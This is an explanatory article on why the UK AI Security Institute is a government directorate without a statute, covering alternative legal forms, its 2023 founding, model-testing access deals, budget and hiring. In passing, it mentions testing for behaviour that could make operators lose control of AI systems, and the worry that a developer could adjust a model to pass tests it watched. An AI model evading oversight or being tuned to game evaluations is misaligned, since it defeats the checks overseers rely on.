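# The UK AI Security Institute's status as a government directorate without a statute

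## What a directorate is and which other forms the institute could have taken

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Its staff test frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI models, often before their developers release them. They look for abilities that could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and for behaviour that could lead to operators losing control of a system. They also brief ministers and allied governments, and give grants to outside researchers. In June 2026 AISI reported annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, and said it had designed itself "like a startup in the government".

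No Act of Parliament created the institute, and none gives it powers over the companies whose models it tests. It started in 2023 as a unit of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Since July 2026 it has belonged to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Ministers made every change to its name and home by decision, without an Act:

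| Date | Name | Home | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | DSIT | The Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced a taskforce |
| September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | DSIT | The government renamed it |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | DSIT | The taskforce's research team became the core of an institute |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute | DSIT | The Technology Secretary changed the name and narrowed the remit |
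| July 2026 | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | A new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT |

The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July 2026, announced the last of these moves in a single sentence that also covered AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. By 18 November 2026, the GOV.UK page for the AI Security Institute listed it under the Cabinet Office. At the start of December, the institute's own site still listed it under DSIT, in the footer below de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the institute's directors had posted on 30 November.

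### A directorate in law and in practice

A directorate is a division of a government department, usually led by an official with the rank of director. Like a company's marketing division, it has no legal existence of its own.

The AI Safety Institute's *AISI Research Unit Application Privacy Notice* (2024), which tells job applicants who will hold their personal data, states that "AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology" (DSIT). Data protection law places duties on a "controller", the person or organisation that decides how to use the data, so the notice had to name one, and it named DSIT. Applicants with complaints wrote to DSIT's data protection officer, and DSIT's computer systems held their files. Successful applicants accepted the job through Civil Service Jobs, the recruitment site for the whole civil service, even if they had applied elsewhere.

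In almost everything it does, the institute acts as part of its department. Its staff are civil servants of the department, and its contracts and grants are the department's. A company that lent it an unreleased model and wanted to sue over a leak would have to sue the government, because the institute is not a separate legal entity. The permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, is its principal accounting officer and so answers to Parliament for how the department spends its money, including the institute's share, a duty that the head of a directorate does not have.

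There is also no legal separation between a directorate and its ministers. English courts have held since the Carltona case of 1943 that a decision an official takes in a minister's name counts as the minister's own. A minister needs no new power to change what a directorate works on. In 2025 the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology told Parliament by letter that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and no further step was needed.

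Closing a directorate is no harder than redirecting it. The staff move to other posts and the contracts stay with the department. Yet in the founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers called the institute "a new institution established for the long-term" and undertook to continue the taskforce's funding every year for the rest of the decade, so long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. The document is a command paper, a policy statement that a minister presents to Parliament and on which Parliament need not vote, and it was not legally binding. The Conservative government that wrote it lost office the following July, and the institute survived because the new Labour ministers wanted to keep it.

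### The other forms

Arm's-length bodies stand further from ministers than a directorate does. The UK government's guidance page *Public bodies* sorts them into three kinds, which are executive agencies, non-ministerial departments and non-departmental public bodies. "Statutory corporation" is a legal description that overlaps with these kinds rather than a fourth kind. Foster (2016), in *Tidying of the quangos*, reported that a review for the Cabinet Office had found the classification "difficult to understand" and "not fit for purpose".

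| Form | Example | Legal person of its own? | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate | The institute | No | Civil servants | The department's budget |
| Executive agency | Met Office | No | Civil servants | Part of the department's request to Parliament, with its own annual accounts |
| Non-ministerial department | Food Standards Agency | Usually | Civil servants | Usually its own request to Parliament |
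| Non-departmental public body | Environment Agency | Usually | Usually public servants outside the civil service | Usually a grant from its sponsor department |
| Statutory corporation | Ofcom | Yes, by Act | Its own employees | Whatever its Act allows; for Ofcom, largely fees from the companies it regulates |

The form closest to a directorate is an executive agency, a unit with its own name, chief executive, targets and published accounts. It is still legally part of its department, and the minister still answers to Parliament for it. Margaret Thatcher's government created the form in 1988 under the Next Steps programme (Dennett 2019, *Arm's length bodies*). The Met Office, the national weather service, shows that a respected scientific organisation can work this way. Becoming an agency would have changed the institute only modestly. It would have gained published accounts and a chief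 executive whom ministers appoint through the Civil Service Commissioners, but it would have been just as easy to abolish. The UK Border Agency, for example, closed within a week of Theresa May, then Home Secretary, announcing its abolition in March 2013.

A non-ministerial department is a government department headed by a senior civil servant, with no minister of its own. The Food Standards Agency is one. The form gives considerable freedom, so Whitehall uses it sparingly. The Treasury advises that such departments "are rarely the right solution", because Parliament worries about losing control over functions that no minister runs, and that the form suits organisations "of some size". The institute, with about a hundred technical staff, would have been a very small one.

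A non-departmental public body, or NDPB, is what most people mean by a quango. It sits outside its parent department. Ministers fund it, usually set its strategic framework and normally appoint the chair and non-executive members of its board, but they don't run it day to day. The Environment Agency, which controls pollution and manages flood risk in England, is a large example. Some NDPBs are ordinary companies or charities with no Act of Parliament behind them, so moving the institute out of its department and giving it a statute are separate steps.

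A statutory corporation is a legal person created by an Act of Parliament, which sets its functions, powers and any protections. Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research, are both statutory corporations. The main protection a statute gives a body is time and a vote in Parliament before ministers can abolish it. The Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of English councils, was a statutory body, so when ministers announced in August 2010 that they would abolish it, they needed an Act to do so. Parliament passed the Act in 2014, after the commission's defenders had a chance to contest it there, and the commission closed in March 2015, more than four years after the announcement.

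### The Cabinet Office's tests

A department cannot choose freely among these forms. The Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's-Length Bodies* says that departments should set up a new body "only as a last resort", after they have exhausted the alternatives. Cabinet Office ministers and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury must approve a fully costed business case before any announcement. Asked in February 2025 whether the last-resort rule was still policy, Baroness Anderson answered "Yes" for the government, according to Parallel Parliament's *Arms Length Bodies* (2025).

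The proposed function must also pass at least one of three tests: it is technical and "needs external expertise to deliver"; it demands "absolute political impartiality", in appearance as well as in fact; or it must be performed "independently of ministers to establish facts and/or figures with integrity". The government published no assessment of the institute against these tests alongside its founding paper, and did not need to, because a directorate is not an arm's-length body.

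The institute easily passes the expertise test. Ministers founded it because government lacked people who understood frontier models, and it recruited researchers from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. But it hired them into a department, which shows that a function can need outside expertise without needing a body outside the department. This test is also the easiest to pass, so it is a poor guide to where the institute belongs.

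Impartiality is harder to judge. Ministers court the companies whose models the institute tests because they want investment and growth, and a finding that a model is dangerous could cost its maker a great deal. An observer might fairly wonder whether a directorate would publish such a finding in the week of a large investment announcement. But under its founding paper, the institute "is not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model, so it has very little to be partial about. While its results are only advice, requiring "absolute" impartiality looks too strong. That would probably change if its tests ever decided what a company could sell.

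The test about establishing facts fits the institute best, because most of its job is to find out what models can do and report it accurately, whether or not the results are convenient. The founding paper argues for a different kind of independence from the one the Cabinet Office means. DSIT wanted evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", meaning independent of the developers, who were mostly evaluating their own models. The paper did not mention independence from ministers. On what seems to me the better reading of the test, the institute passes because ministers also have an interest in the results.

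So the institute would easily have passed one test and had a good case for passing another. But passing a test only allows a proposal to go forward. The department must then show that there is "no viable alternative", and the Cabinet Office's own list of alternatives includes doing the work in-house. Each year that an existing directorate works well therefore weakens the case for replacing it. The guidance also repeats a point from the Treasury's spending manual, that the need for independence does not by itself determine a body's form, because independence comes from specifying how the body is to operate. On that view, the remedy for a directorate that is too close to ministers might be a published set of operating rules, which costs much less than a new organisation.

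There is a reasonable case that the rules themselves are wrong. In *When should public bodies exist* (2023), the Institute for Government pointed out that the tests had not changed since 2010 and called them poorly suited to the complexity of the modern state. In its summary, the think tank more bluntly calls the last-resort rule "at best distracting" and at worst counterproductive, and says it helped push ministers into outsourcing probation and abolishing the Audit Commission. According to a transcript published by UK Parliament, one speaker at a Commons committee hearing gave two further reasons for arm's-length bodies that the tests leave out: they can take a longer view, and some can deal credibly with private companies because they are not acting for the government of the day. Both reasons are relevant to an institute that asks companies to hand over their most valuable unreleased products.

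The second of those reasons also supports the opposite conclusion in this case. The institute lists backing from No 10 among its assets. The founding paper argued that only governments can run tests touching on national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. A company might well prefer to show a model with alarming abilities to people close to the security services. I would not expect a change of legal form to affect companies' behaviour much.

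The Cabinet Office's *Setting Up a New Arm's-Length Body (ALB)* (2024) guides officials through the work that follows approval of a new body, which includes appointing a board and chair, making a written agreement with the sponsor department, setting up separate accounts and holding a first review after 18 to 24 months. If the body needs legislation, its sponsor also has to bid for a place in the government's programme of bills. The committee that manages the programme usually receives about twice as many bids as there are places.

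### Existence, powers and independence

A British public body can have legal existence, legal powers over others or independence of judgement without having the other two. People arguing about the institute's status tend to confuse the three. A body with legal existence is a person in law, so it can own property and sign contracts. A body with legal powers over others can, for example, demand documents or forbid a sale. A body with independence of judgement reaches its own conclusions, and ministers cannot alter them.

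Great British Energy, the state-owned energy company, is a separate legal entity, so it can buy a wind farm in its own name. It has no power to compel anybody, and it must follow any directions the Secretary of State gives it under the Great British Energy Act 2025.

The Investment Security Unit is a team of civil servants that uses legal powers but has no legal existence of its own. Ministers moved it out of the Cabinet Office in the same reshuffle that brought the institute in. The unit operates the National Security and Investment Act 2021, under which ministers can block or unwind the takeover of a company. The powers belong to the minister, who also makes the decision.

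If the institute needed only independence, it could follow the model of the Migration Advisory Committee. The committee's members, mostly economists, advise on immigration policy. No statute created the committee and it has no power to compel evidence, but its members reach their own conclusions and publish them, and ministers who disagree have to say so in public.

Mixtures of these forms are also possible. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport and has no separate legal existence, but its inspectors have legal powers to enter premises, seize wreckage and summon witnesses, and the law protects their investigations from interference. Parliament could similarly give the institute a right to test models before release while keeping it inside its department. It could also make the institute a statutory corporation without giving it such powers, which would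 leave it as dependent on the goodwill of AI companies as it is now.

Putting the institute "on a statutory footing" could mean changing its legal form or giving it statutory powers. In July 2025 an MP asked whether it would receive such powers. The junior minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems, and she made no commitment (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In October 2026, as calls for regulation grew, Taylor asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Both questions are about powers, so a new legal form would not settle them.

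The institute has no legal existence of its own and no powers. No rule guarantees its independence of judgement, so whether it has any can only be judged from how it behaves in practice. The best recent evidence is the directors' letter to Burnham of 29 November 2026, which shows that civil servants in a directorate can give a Prime Minister bad news in plain words. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report, the directors told him that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this.

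The letter is weaker evidence of the institute's independence than it looks, because its warning was useful to the Prime Minister. Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee the next day in support of the international agreement he was proposing, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that he asked the institute to publish it. The Food Standards Agency has the power to publish the advice it gives ministers under the Food Standards Act 1999, which created the agency. The institute has no equivalent power, so a Prime Minister would be entitled to withhold a letter from its directors, subject only to freedom of information law and the chance of a leak.

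## Why the institute was set up inside a department in 2023

The Prime Minister's control over the institute dates from its founding. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative Prime Minister at the time, took a personal interest in the risks of AI, and the institute grew out of a taskforce whose chair reported to him. It opened a little over six months after the first funding for the taskforce.

### From taskforce to institute

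Ministers first mentioned the taskforce in March 2023, in an update to their foreign and defence strategy. On 24 April Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, gave it £100 million and a mainly economic job. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, it would build "sovereign" British capability in foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and spread their use, with pilots in public services within six months. Safety was included mostly to get businesses and the public to trust the technology. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which their predecessors had set up inside the business department in 2020 to secure Covid vaccines. The new taskforce had no chair yet, so Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, advised the Prime Minister and Donelan while they looked for one.

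Ministers chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018, to lead the taskforce. His term began on 12 June, according to the UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, and ministers announced it on 18 June. By then, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* put safety research first, because Sunak had decided to host a world summit on AI safety later that year. Ministers had changed the taskforce's main job in eight weeks without needing Parliament. Hogarth also had to follow the department's rules on conflicts of interest. He had been an early backer of Anthropic, one of the companies whose models his team would test, and he sold his stake, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026.

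On 7 September the taskforce took the name Frontier AI Taskforce and Hogarth published its first progress report. When he arrived, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks later the team had a combined 50 years of experience in the field, the measure Hogarth had chosen for himself. The taskforce's new director, Ollie Ilott, came from Downing Street, where he had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office.

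The taskforce was part of DSIT, under the same accounting officer, ministers and Treasury controls as the rest of the department. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in September that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government", though Hogarth called it "a start-up inside government" in the same report. The one departure from normal practice was that Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. In June ministers had promised the taskforce the Vaccine Taskforce's "agility and delegated authority", but the September statement suggests that this promise included no special legal or financial freedom.

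Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, in a speech at the Royal Society. Four days later the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its second progress report that its team had 150 years of collective experience and that Jade Leung had joined from OpenAI. On 2 November, as the Bletchley Park summit closed, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

In the founding paper, ministers divided the taskforce's work. The institute kept the chair, the advisory board, the researchers and the safety research. Finding uses for AI in the public sector and building up British capability, which had been most of the April remit, stayed with DSIT's policy teams. Ministers did not state the institute's legal form in the paper. They called it a "state-backed organisation" and promised to recruit a chief executive, a title more usual in an agency than in a directorate. A year later Ilott was still running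 it as director.

### What the Prime Minister's backing achieved

Sunak secured early access to AI companies' models, the most valuable thing he got for the taskforce, before it had a chair. In May 2023 he met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), each agreed to let the UK government test their latest models before release, which no other country had managed. Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, announced the deal on 12 June as "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

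Nobody had settled what those words meant. Officials asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system. The companies refused, since handing their most valuable property to one government would make it hard to refuse others. Officials then realised that their planned tests would work through an ordinary chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. A company could still watch the tests on its own servers and adjust a model to pass them, so the two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. TIME reported that officials came away believing it was far more important to keep the companies friendly than to press them. Sunak's backing had persuaded the companies to negotiate, but it gave his officials little leverage over them.

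The deal widened at the Bletchley summit, where nine companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release, according to Hogarth's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024). Bracknell News noted that the agreement was voluntary, and Perrigo's *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (2023) described its details as "light". It still led to testing, and by 5 February 2024 the institute had begun to examine models before their release. In November 2024 its leaders said it had evaluated 16 models. TIME counted at least three that were tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the models the institute tested in its first year may therefore already have been released.

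Ministers also helped in less visible ways. No 10's data science team worked with the taskforce on computing power in its first months, and the founding paper gave the institute priority on the new national AI supercomputers. Before the summit the government published an analysis of AI risks that included previously classified information, which Hogarth called an unusual decision. Donelan gave the institute more of her time than a Cabinet minister usually gives a junior team deep in a department. In April 2024 she signed an agreement with Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, for the two countries' institutes to test models together. A month later Donelan announced a partnership with Canada, as the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) records.

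### The case for staying inside government

Sunak (2023) made the core of the case in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered in October. He said that the only people testing AI for safety were the companies building it, and that competition gave them reasons to hurry. He would not rely on them "marking their own homework", and he added that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security". He also refused to rush to regulate, asking how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". Instead, he wanted to build the capability to understand and test the models "within government".

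As the summit closed, he said that binding requirements would probably be needed, but that it was time to move quickly without them.

Hogarth argued that the government needed to gain AI expertise quickly. In his first report he quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as saying of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth replied that this could not stay true if society was to cope with the pace of change, and that he was hiring experts "into government at start-up speed". In October he gave the work a deadline, because he expected a handful of companies to finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024. The following May he wrote that "the government can only keep pace if it can ship fast and iterate".

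The taskforce's ties to the intelligence agencies gave some support to Sunak's point about national security. Its first advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, along with a deputy national security adviser and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security.

Together, these reasons make a good case for setting up the institute inside a department. A government has to understand a technology before it can tell whether to regulate it, or regulate it well. Its experts need access to secrets, must be close to the ministers who will act on their findings, and have to be in place before the next models arrive. On this view, it helped that the institute was not a regulator, because ministers wanted advice on what to regulate from people with no rules of their own to defend.

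Sunak and Hogarth argued for a team inside government rather than leaving the job to companies or legislating at once. The founding paper, Hogarth's four progress reports and Sunak's two speeches do not compare a directorate with an agency or a statutory body. Officials may have compared them in private advice, but ministers did not publicly explain why they made the team a unit of DSIT.

Other reasons for keeping the institute inside government appeared only later and should not be taken as motives for the 2023 decision. CEPA, a Washington think tank, traced the institute's close partnership with the American government to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group that includes both countries. Leung told TIME that there were no really legitimate sources of decisions about dangerous AI "aside from governments", expanding on Sunak's remark about the legitimacy of nation states. TIME suggested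 in January 2025 that the institute's selling point might be its stability compared with the political uncertainty in Washington, but eighteen months later a new Prime Minister abolished the department it belonged to.

### Which reasons needed a directorate

Speed is the most likely reason the institute was set up inside a department. A department can start a team with money it already controls, without waiting for Parliament to pass a law. ARIA, a statutory body, was announced in February 2021 but not formally created until January 2023. DSIT's data protection bill, introduced in March 2023, had still not passed when Sunak called the 2024 general election, and it fell. A bill to create the institute, introduced after Bletchley, would have run the same risk, and Hogarth's deadline for the next models would have passed while Parliament debated it.

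Like a directorate, an executive agency can be created without an Act, but it needs Cabinet Office approval and takes time to set up. Ministers announced what became the UK Health Security Agency in August 2020, and it took up its full duties in October 2021. That agency had to absorb NHS Test and Trace and much of Public Health England, a far bigger job than housing a few dozen researchers. Even so, an agency first announced in April 2023 would probably have missed the summit in November.

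This explains why the institute started as a directorate, but not why it stayed one. By February 2024 it had a settled mission, a research team and tests under way, and ministers could have turned it into an agency over the following year without stopping the work. Parliament could have passed a statute later still, while the institute kept running.

The direct line to the Prime Minister had little to do with legal form. Most directors in Whitehall report to a more senior official and seldom deal with No 10, but Hogarth reported to Sunak because Sunak wanted him to. Clifford is the best evidence that legal form mattered little. He chaired ARIA, a statutory corporation, while also advising Sunak on the taskforce, representing him in preparations for the summit and serving as vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. He did this other work in his own right, not on ARIA's behalf, so his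 case doesn't prove that a statutory body would have had the same access, but it does show that nobody in Downing Street thought the two roles incompatible.

The agreements with developers support the same conclusion. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei promised the Prime Minister access to their models in May, when the taskforce was a few weeks old and had almost no staff, so they could hardly have been relying on its place in DSIT. They would probably have opened their models to any body Sunak named, provided that it kept their secrets. A directorate does, though, have fewer people between the Prime Minister and the work, and No 10 can easily lend it staff. Ilott's move was an ordinary transfer between civil service jobs. He could have moved to an executive agency in the same way, but joining a statutory corporation would usually have meant a secondment or leaving the civil service.

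Sunak was right that outsiders cannot do some of the testing, but "government" in his sentence covers much more than departments. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does secret research on chemical and biological weapons at Porton Down, is an executive agency of the Ministry of Defence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which oversees security at nuclear sites, is a statutory corporation. Both handle material at least as sensitive as that in the institute's early tests. Foreign partners did not insist on a directorate either. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Singapore named the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a statutory board, as the institute's testing partner. The intelligence agencies needed to trust the institute's people, buildings and computers, but they could have vetted them under any of these forms.

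A body that informs policy without regulating can take any institutional form in Whitehall. The Climate Change Committee, for example, was created by Act of Parliament and advises the government on cutting emissions, but regulates nobody. Calling the institute "not a regulator" was therefore a reason to withhold powers from it, but not a reason to place it inside a department. Physical and social closeness to officials did offer some advantage. DSIT's officials were still working out how Britain should regulate AI in the winter of 2023, and researchers in the same department could tell them informally about unfinished results. An executive agency would have kept most of that closeness, while a statutory corporation with its own board would have lost some of it, because it would have had to consider what it was formally advising.

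The best argument for a directorate in 2023, which neither Sunak nor Hogarth made, is that an Act has to set out what a body is for, and ministers changed their minds about that between April and June. An Act drafted in April would have described an organisation for building sovereign capability and spreading AI through public services. Sunak's remark about writing laws for things we do not yet understand was about regulating companies, but it applies better to the taskforce itself. A very broadly worded Act might have avoided the problem, but Parliament tends to resist giving a new body money and a vague purpose. The argument also weakens with time, because once an organisation has done the same job for several years, a drafter can write down its functions.

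The people running the institute had reached a similar view by its first anniversary. In *Our First Year*, written in November 2024, Ilott and Leung welcomed the new Labour government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing as "a critical step" towards the power and independence it would need over the long term. As civil servants writing on an official website, they were unlikely to criticise their ministers' plan, but they did not have to mention independence as well as power.

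## Money, pay and hiring inside a department

While Ilott and Leung looked ahead to independence, the institute had the more immediate problem of competing with some of the world's richest companies for researchers. It had to do so on a department's budget and under rules that Parliament wrote for the whole civil service.

### The budget

The various figures given for the institute's funding are confusing mostly because they cover different periods. The £100 million of April 2023 was initial funding for the taskforce, before safety became its main job, so it was not a budget for safety research.

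In October 2025, DSIT's research and development plans to 2029/30 allocated the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025).

| Financial year (April to March) | Published figure for the institute |
|---|---|
| 2023/24 | £100 million announced for the taskforce, not an annual budget |
| 2024/25 | None in DSIT's plans, which begin a year later |
| 2025/26 | £66 million |
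| 2026/27 | £60 million |
| 2027/28 | £60 million |
| 2028/29 | £60 million |
| 2029/30 | £60 million |

The last four rows add up to £240 million, which ministers announced in June 2025 at the Spending Review, when the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years ahead. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the money came out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding the AI industry and the use of AI. The £240 million covers all four years, so reading it as one year's money overstates the annual budget fourfold. It replaces the earlier £66 million a year.

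The £66 million and £240 million in DSIT's official plans add up to £306 million over five years. Some accounts instead give £360 million, perhaps because someone swapped two digits or multiplied £60 million by six years.

The settlement was a small cut, though ministers presented it as an investment. The budget falls by 9% in the first year and then stays flat in cash while prices rise. If inflation ran at 2% a year, the £60 million budget for 2029/30 would be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, a sixth less than the institute had that year. DSIT's total research budget grows in real terms over the same period. In a footnote, DSIT described the institute's funding as enough "to maintain current operations", a modest aim in such a fast-changing field. In June 2026 the institute still reported annual funding of £66 million, two months into a year for which DSIT had planned £60 million.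 It may have been quoting the old figure, or DSIT may have added to the planned budget.

The institute had the smallest of the nine budget lines in DSIT's plans. ARIA's allocation for the same four years, £1.22 billion, was about five times as large. Outside researchers receive part of the money from the institute, which put its grant funding at more than £15 million. In March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on AI misuse and the protection of critical systems. It later offered researchers up to £1 million each through the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems controllable.

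The institute's actual spending is harder to find. In its annual report and accounts for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) divided its total spending of £15.5 billion among a dozen main areas, none of which was the institute. At £66 million, the institute would have made up 0.4% of the total. Auditors check the department's accounts as a whole, so the public can compare the institute's planned spending from year to year but can't check it against what the institute actually spent.

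### Who could cut the money

Three groups had some control over the institute's budget while it was part of DSIT, and those closest to the institute had the most freedom.

The Treasury sets each department's total budget. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set budgets for day-to-day spending until 2028–29 and for capital, or investment, until 2029–30. Government accounts treat research as investment, and the institute's allocation runs to the later date, so most of it is probably capital. The settlement required no new decision on the institute's funding until it ended in March 2030, but ministers can reopen a settlement at any time, and the Labour government had planned another spending review for 2027.

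Parliament votes on the money every year, but only in large blocks. For 2026–27 DSIT asked MPs for £15.2 billion of capital, £38.9 million less than the government had promised in the Spending Review, and £917.8 million of day-to-day spending, £68.9 million more. The drop in capital was small for the department but equal to more than half of the institute's annual budget. DSIT also changed its 2025–26 limits partway through the year with a Supplementary Estimate, which Parliament votes on in the same way. An MP who wanted to protect the institute could not have voted on its funding separately, because no block was specific to it.

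DSIT's ministers and senior officials held most of the power over the institute's budget. The department described the figures in its October 2025 plans as a guide, and said it would move money between years, reuse underspends and "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected". A Secretary of State could have taken £10 million from the institute mid-year without a parliamentary vote. The permanent secretary would have had to be satisfied that the new use of the money was proper and good value, but that duty does not protect any particular team's budget.

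A ring-fence, a Treasury condition that stops a department from spending a sum on anything else, would have helped protect the institute's budget. DSIT did not describe the institute's allocation as ring-fenced, and the ring-fenced money it discussed in its review of the year's spending was for depreciation, the loss in value of assets as they age. Treasury rules restrict departments from moving capital into day-to-day spending, so ministers could not easily have used a research budget to pay for more press officers, but they could have given it to another research programme.

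Long contracts protect spending from cuts, and the institute mostly lacked that protection. The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) put the department's long-term contracts that it could not cancel at £21.7 billion, or 34% of its allocation from 2025–26 to 2028–29, so any savings had to come from the rest. An institute that spends heavily on people with two-year appointments is fairly easy to shrink, because its managers can choose not to replace those who leave.

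The department's freedom to move money could also have helped the institute. In 2025–26 DSIT underspent its capital budget by £132.4 million, twice the institute's annual cost. Delays to a supercomputer project in the department's AI group accounted for £21.3 million of that. With money left over late in the financial year, DSIT could quickly give a small team a few million pounds more without going back to the Treasury. Larger sums could take longer, because new investments of between £5 million and £40 million went to one departmental committee and those above £40 million went to another.

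### Hiring without an open competition

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit, after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces the rule. Normally a department advertises a post, scores the applications against published criteria, interviews a shortlist and offers the job to the highest-scoring candidate, who then goes through security checks. The process often takes months.

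In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission that the usual recruitment process would not work for the people it wanted to hire. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that such candidates normally start work within a week of applying. DSIT made the formal case, arguing that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent strategic goal and that the skills it needed did not exist elsewhere in government.

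The Act allows the Civil Service Commission to exempt appointments from competition if the exemption meets the needs of the civil service or lets the service join a government employment scheme. The institute relied on the first ground. The Commission has drawn up ten categories of exception for departments to use, and Exception 1 covers temporary appointments.

The Civil Service Commission usually considers senior appointments one at a time. It must approve in advance the appointment of anyone at or above Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service, the grade of most directors. Its monthly list, *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026), has an entry for 6 January that records the approval of a Director of Data at Ofwat, the water regulator, for 24 months. A team hiring a dozen senior scientists this way would have to make a dozen separate cases while competitors made their offers.

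For the institute, the Commission tried a new arrangement it named "Class Approvals", in which it approved a type of appointment in advance and left the institute to choose the people. The institute could hire a small number of staff this way if the roles were of an agreed kind and each candidate passed several technical and behavioural interviews. DSIT then reported each appointment to the Commission. The monthly list gives the date the Commission approved an appointment, but for class approvals, the Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) gives the date the department notified it. In April 2025 DSIT notified the Commission of a Head of Testing, on a 24-month appointment, and five days later of a Head of Alignment, both at Pay Band 2.

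The Commission started with a small quota, watched how the institute used it, and then raised DSIT's allowance. The Commission's chief executive, Kate Owen, denied that it had lowered standards. She is probably right about ability, since several technical interviews test a machine-learning researcher better than the written statements often used in civil service applications. But open competition also guards against favouritism, which matters in a field where many of the leading people have worked together. The Commission responded by monitoring the appointments and publishing the names of senior appointees. These measures are useful, but they don't give a better candidate who never heard about the job a chance to apply.

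Both parties to the arrangement had good reason to call it a success. The Commission's account does not include how many people the institute hired this way or how long each appointment took, so the size of the gain is unknown. Most appointments probably took longer than a week, because recruits hired under the exception still had to pass a criminal record check and get baseline security clearance before starting. The institute also strongly preferred people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, with higher clearance for some roles.

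The institute also continued to advertise jobs, and ran open competitions for its top posts, including *Chief Research Officer*. Adam Beaumont, who became the institute's director in 2025, chaired the selection panel for DSIT's *Deputy director research unit artificial intelligence*, a research post one level below director. The panel was made up of senior people from across the department. Ordinary competitions seem to have suited posts that the institute did not need to fill quickly.

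### Pay

Slow hiring was easier to fix than low pay, because the Commission could speed up hiring with a new procedure, while raising pay costs money. Departments pay most staff according to grade, within limits that the Treasury sets each year. For senior civil servants, the government sets pay bands centrally after advice from an independent review body, and Treasury ministers must approve the highest salaries.

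The institute had no general exemption from civil service pay scales, but it had permission to add large allowances to salaries. Its 2025 advertisements for researchers and engineers offered roughly £65,000 to £145,000, made up of the normal salary for a civil service grade and a technical allowance. For the most senior researchers, the allowance was larger than the salary. Even the lowest offer was above the median pay at DSIT and its agencies, which was £61,431 in 2025–26.

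The institute's own director had no such pay premium. The advertisement for the post, *Director AISI*, which was online in June 2026, gave a salary range of £100,000 to £162,500, the standard band for civil service directors in 2025–26.

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its work on measuring whether its models had dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. The salary was $555,000 a year (about £410,000), plus shares. The institute's director oversees similar tests on the models of several companies, including OpenAI, and would earn £162,500 at the top of the pay range. OpenAI's salary was about two and a half times that.

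The civil service pension narrows the gap. DSIT paid 28.97% of pensionable salary into the main civil service scheme, or about £47,000 a year on £162,500, which takes the package to nearly £210,000. OpenAI's salary alone was still almost twice that. This comparison overstates the gap a little because OpenAI advertised the job in San Francisco, where salaries and rents are far higher than in London. But it also leaves out the OpenAI shares, which could be worth more than the salary given how fast the company is growing.

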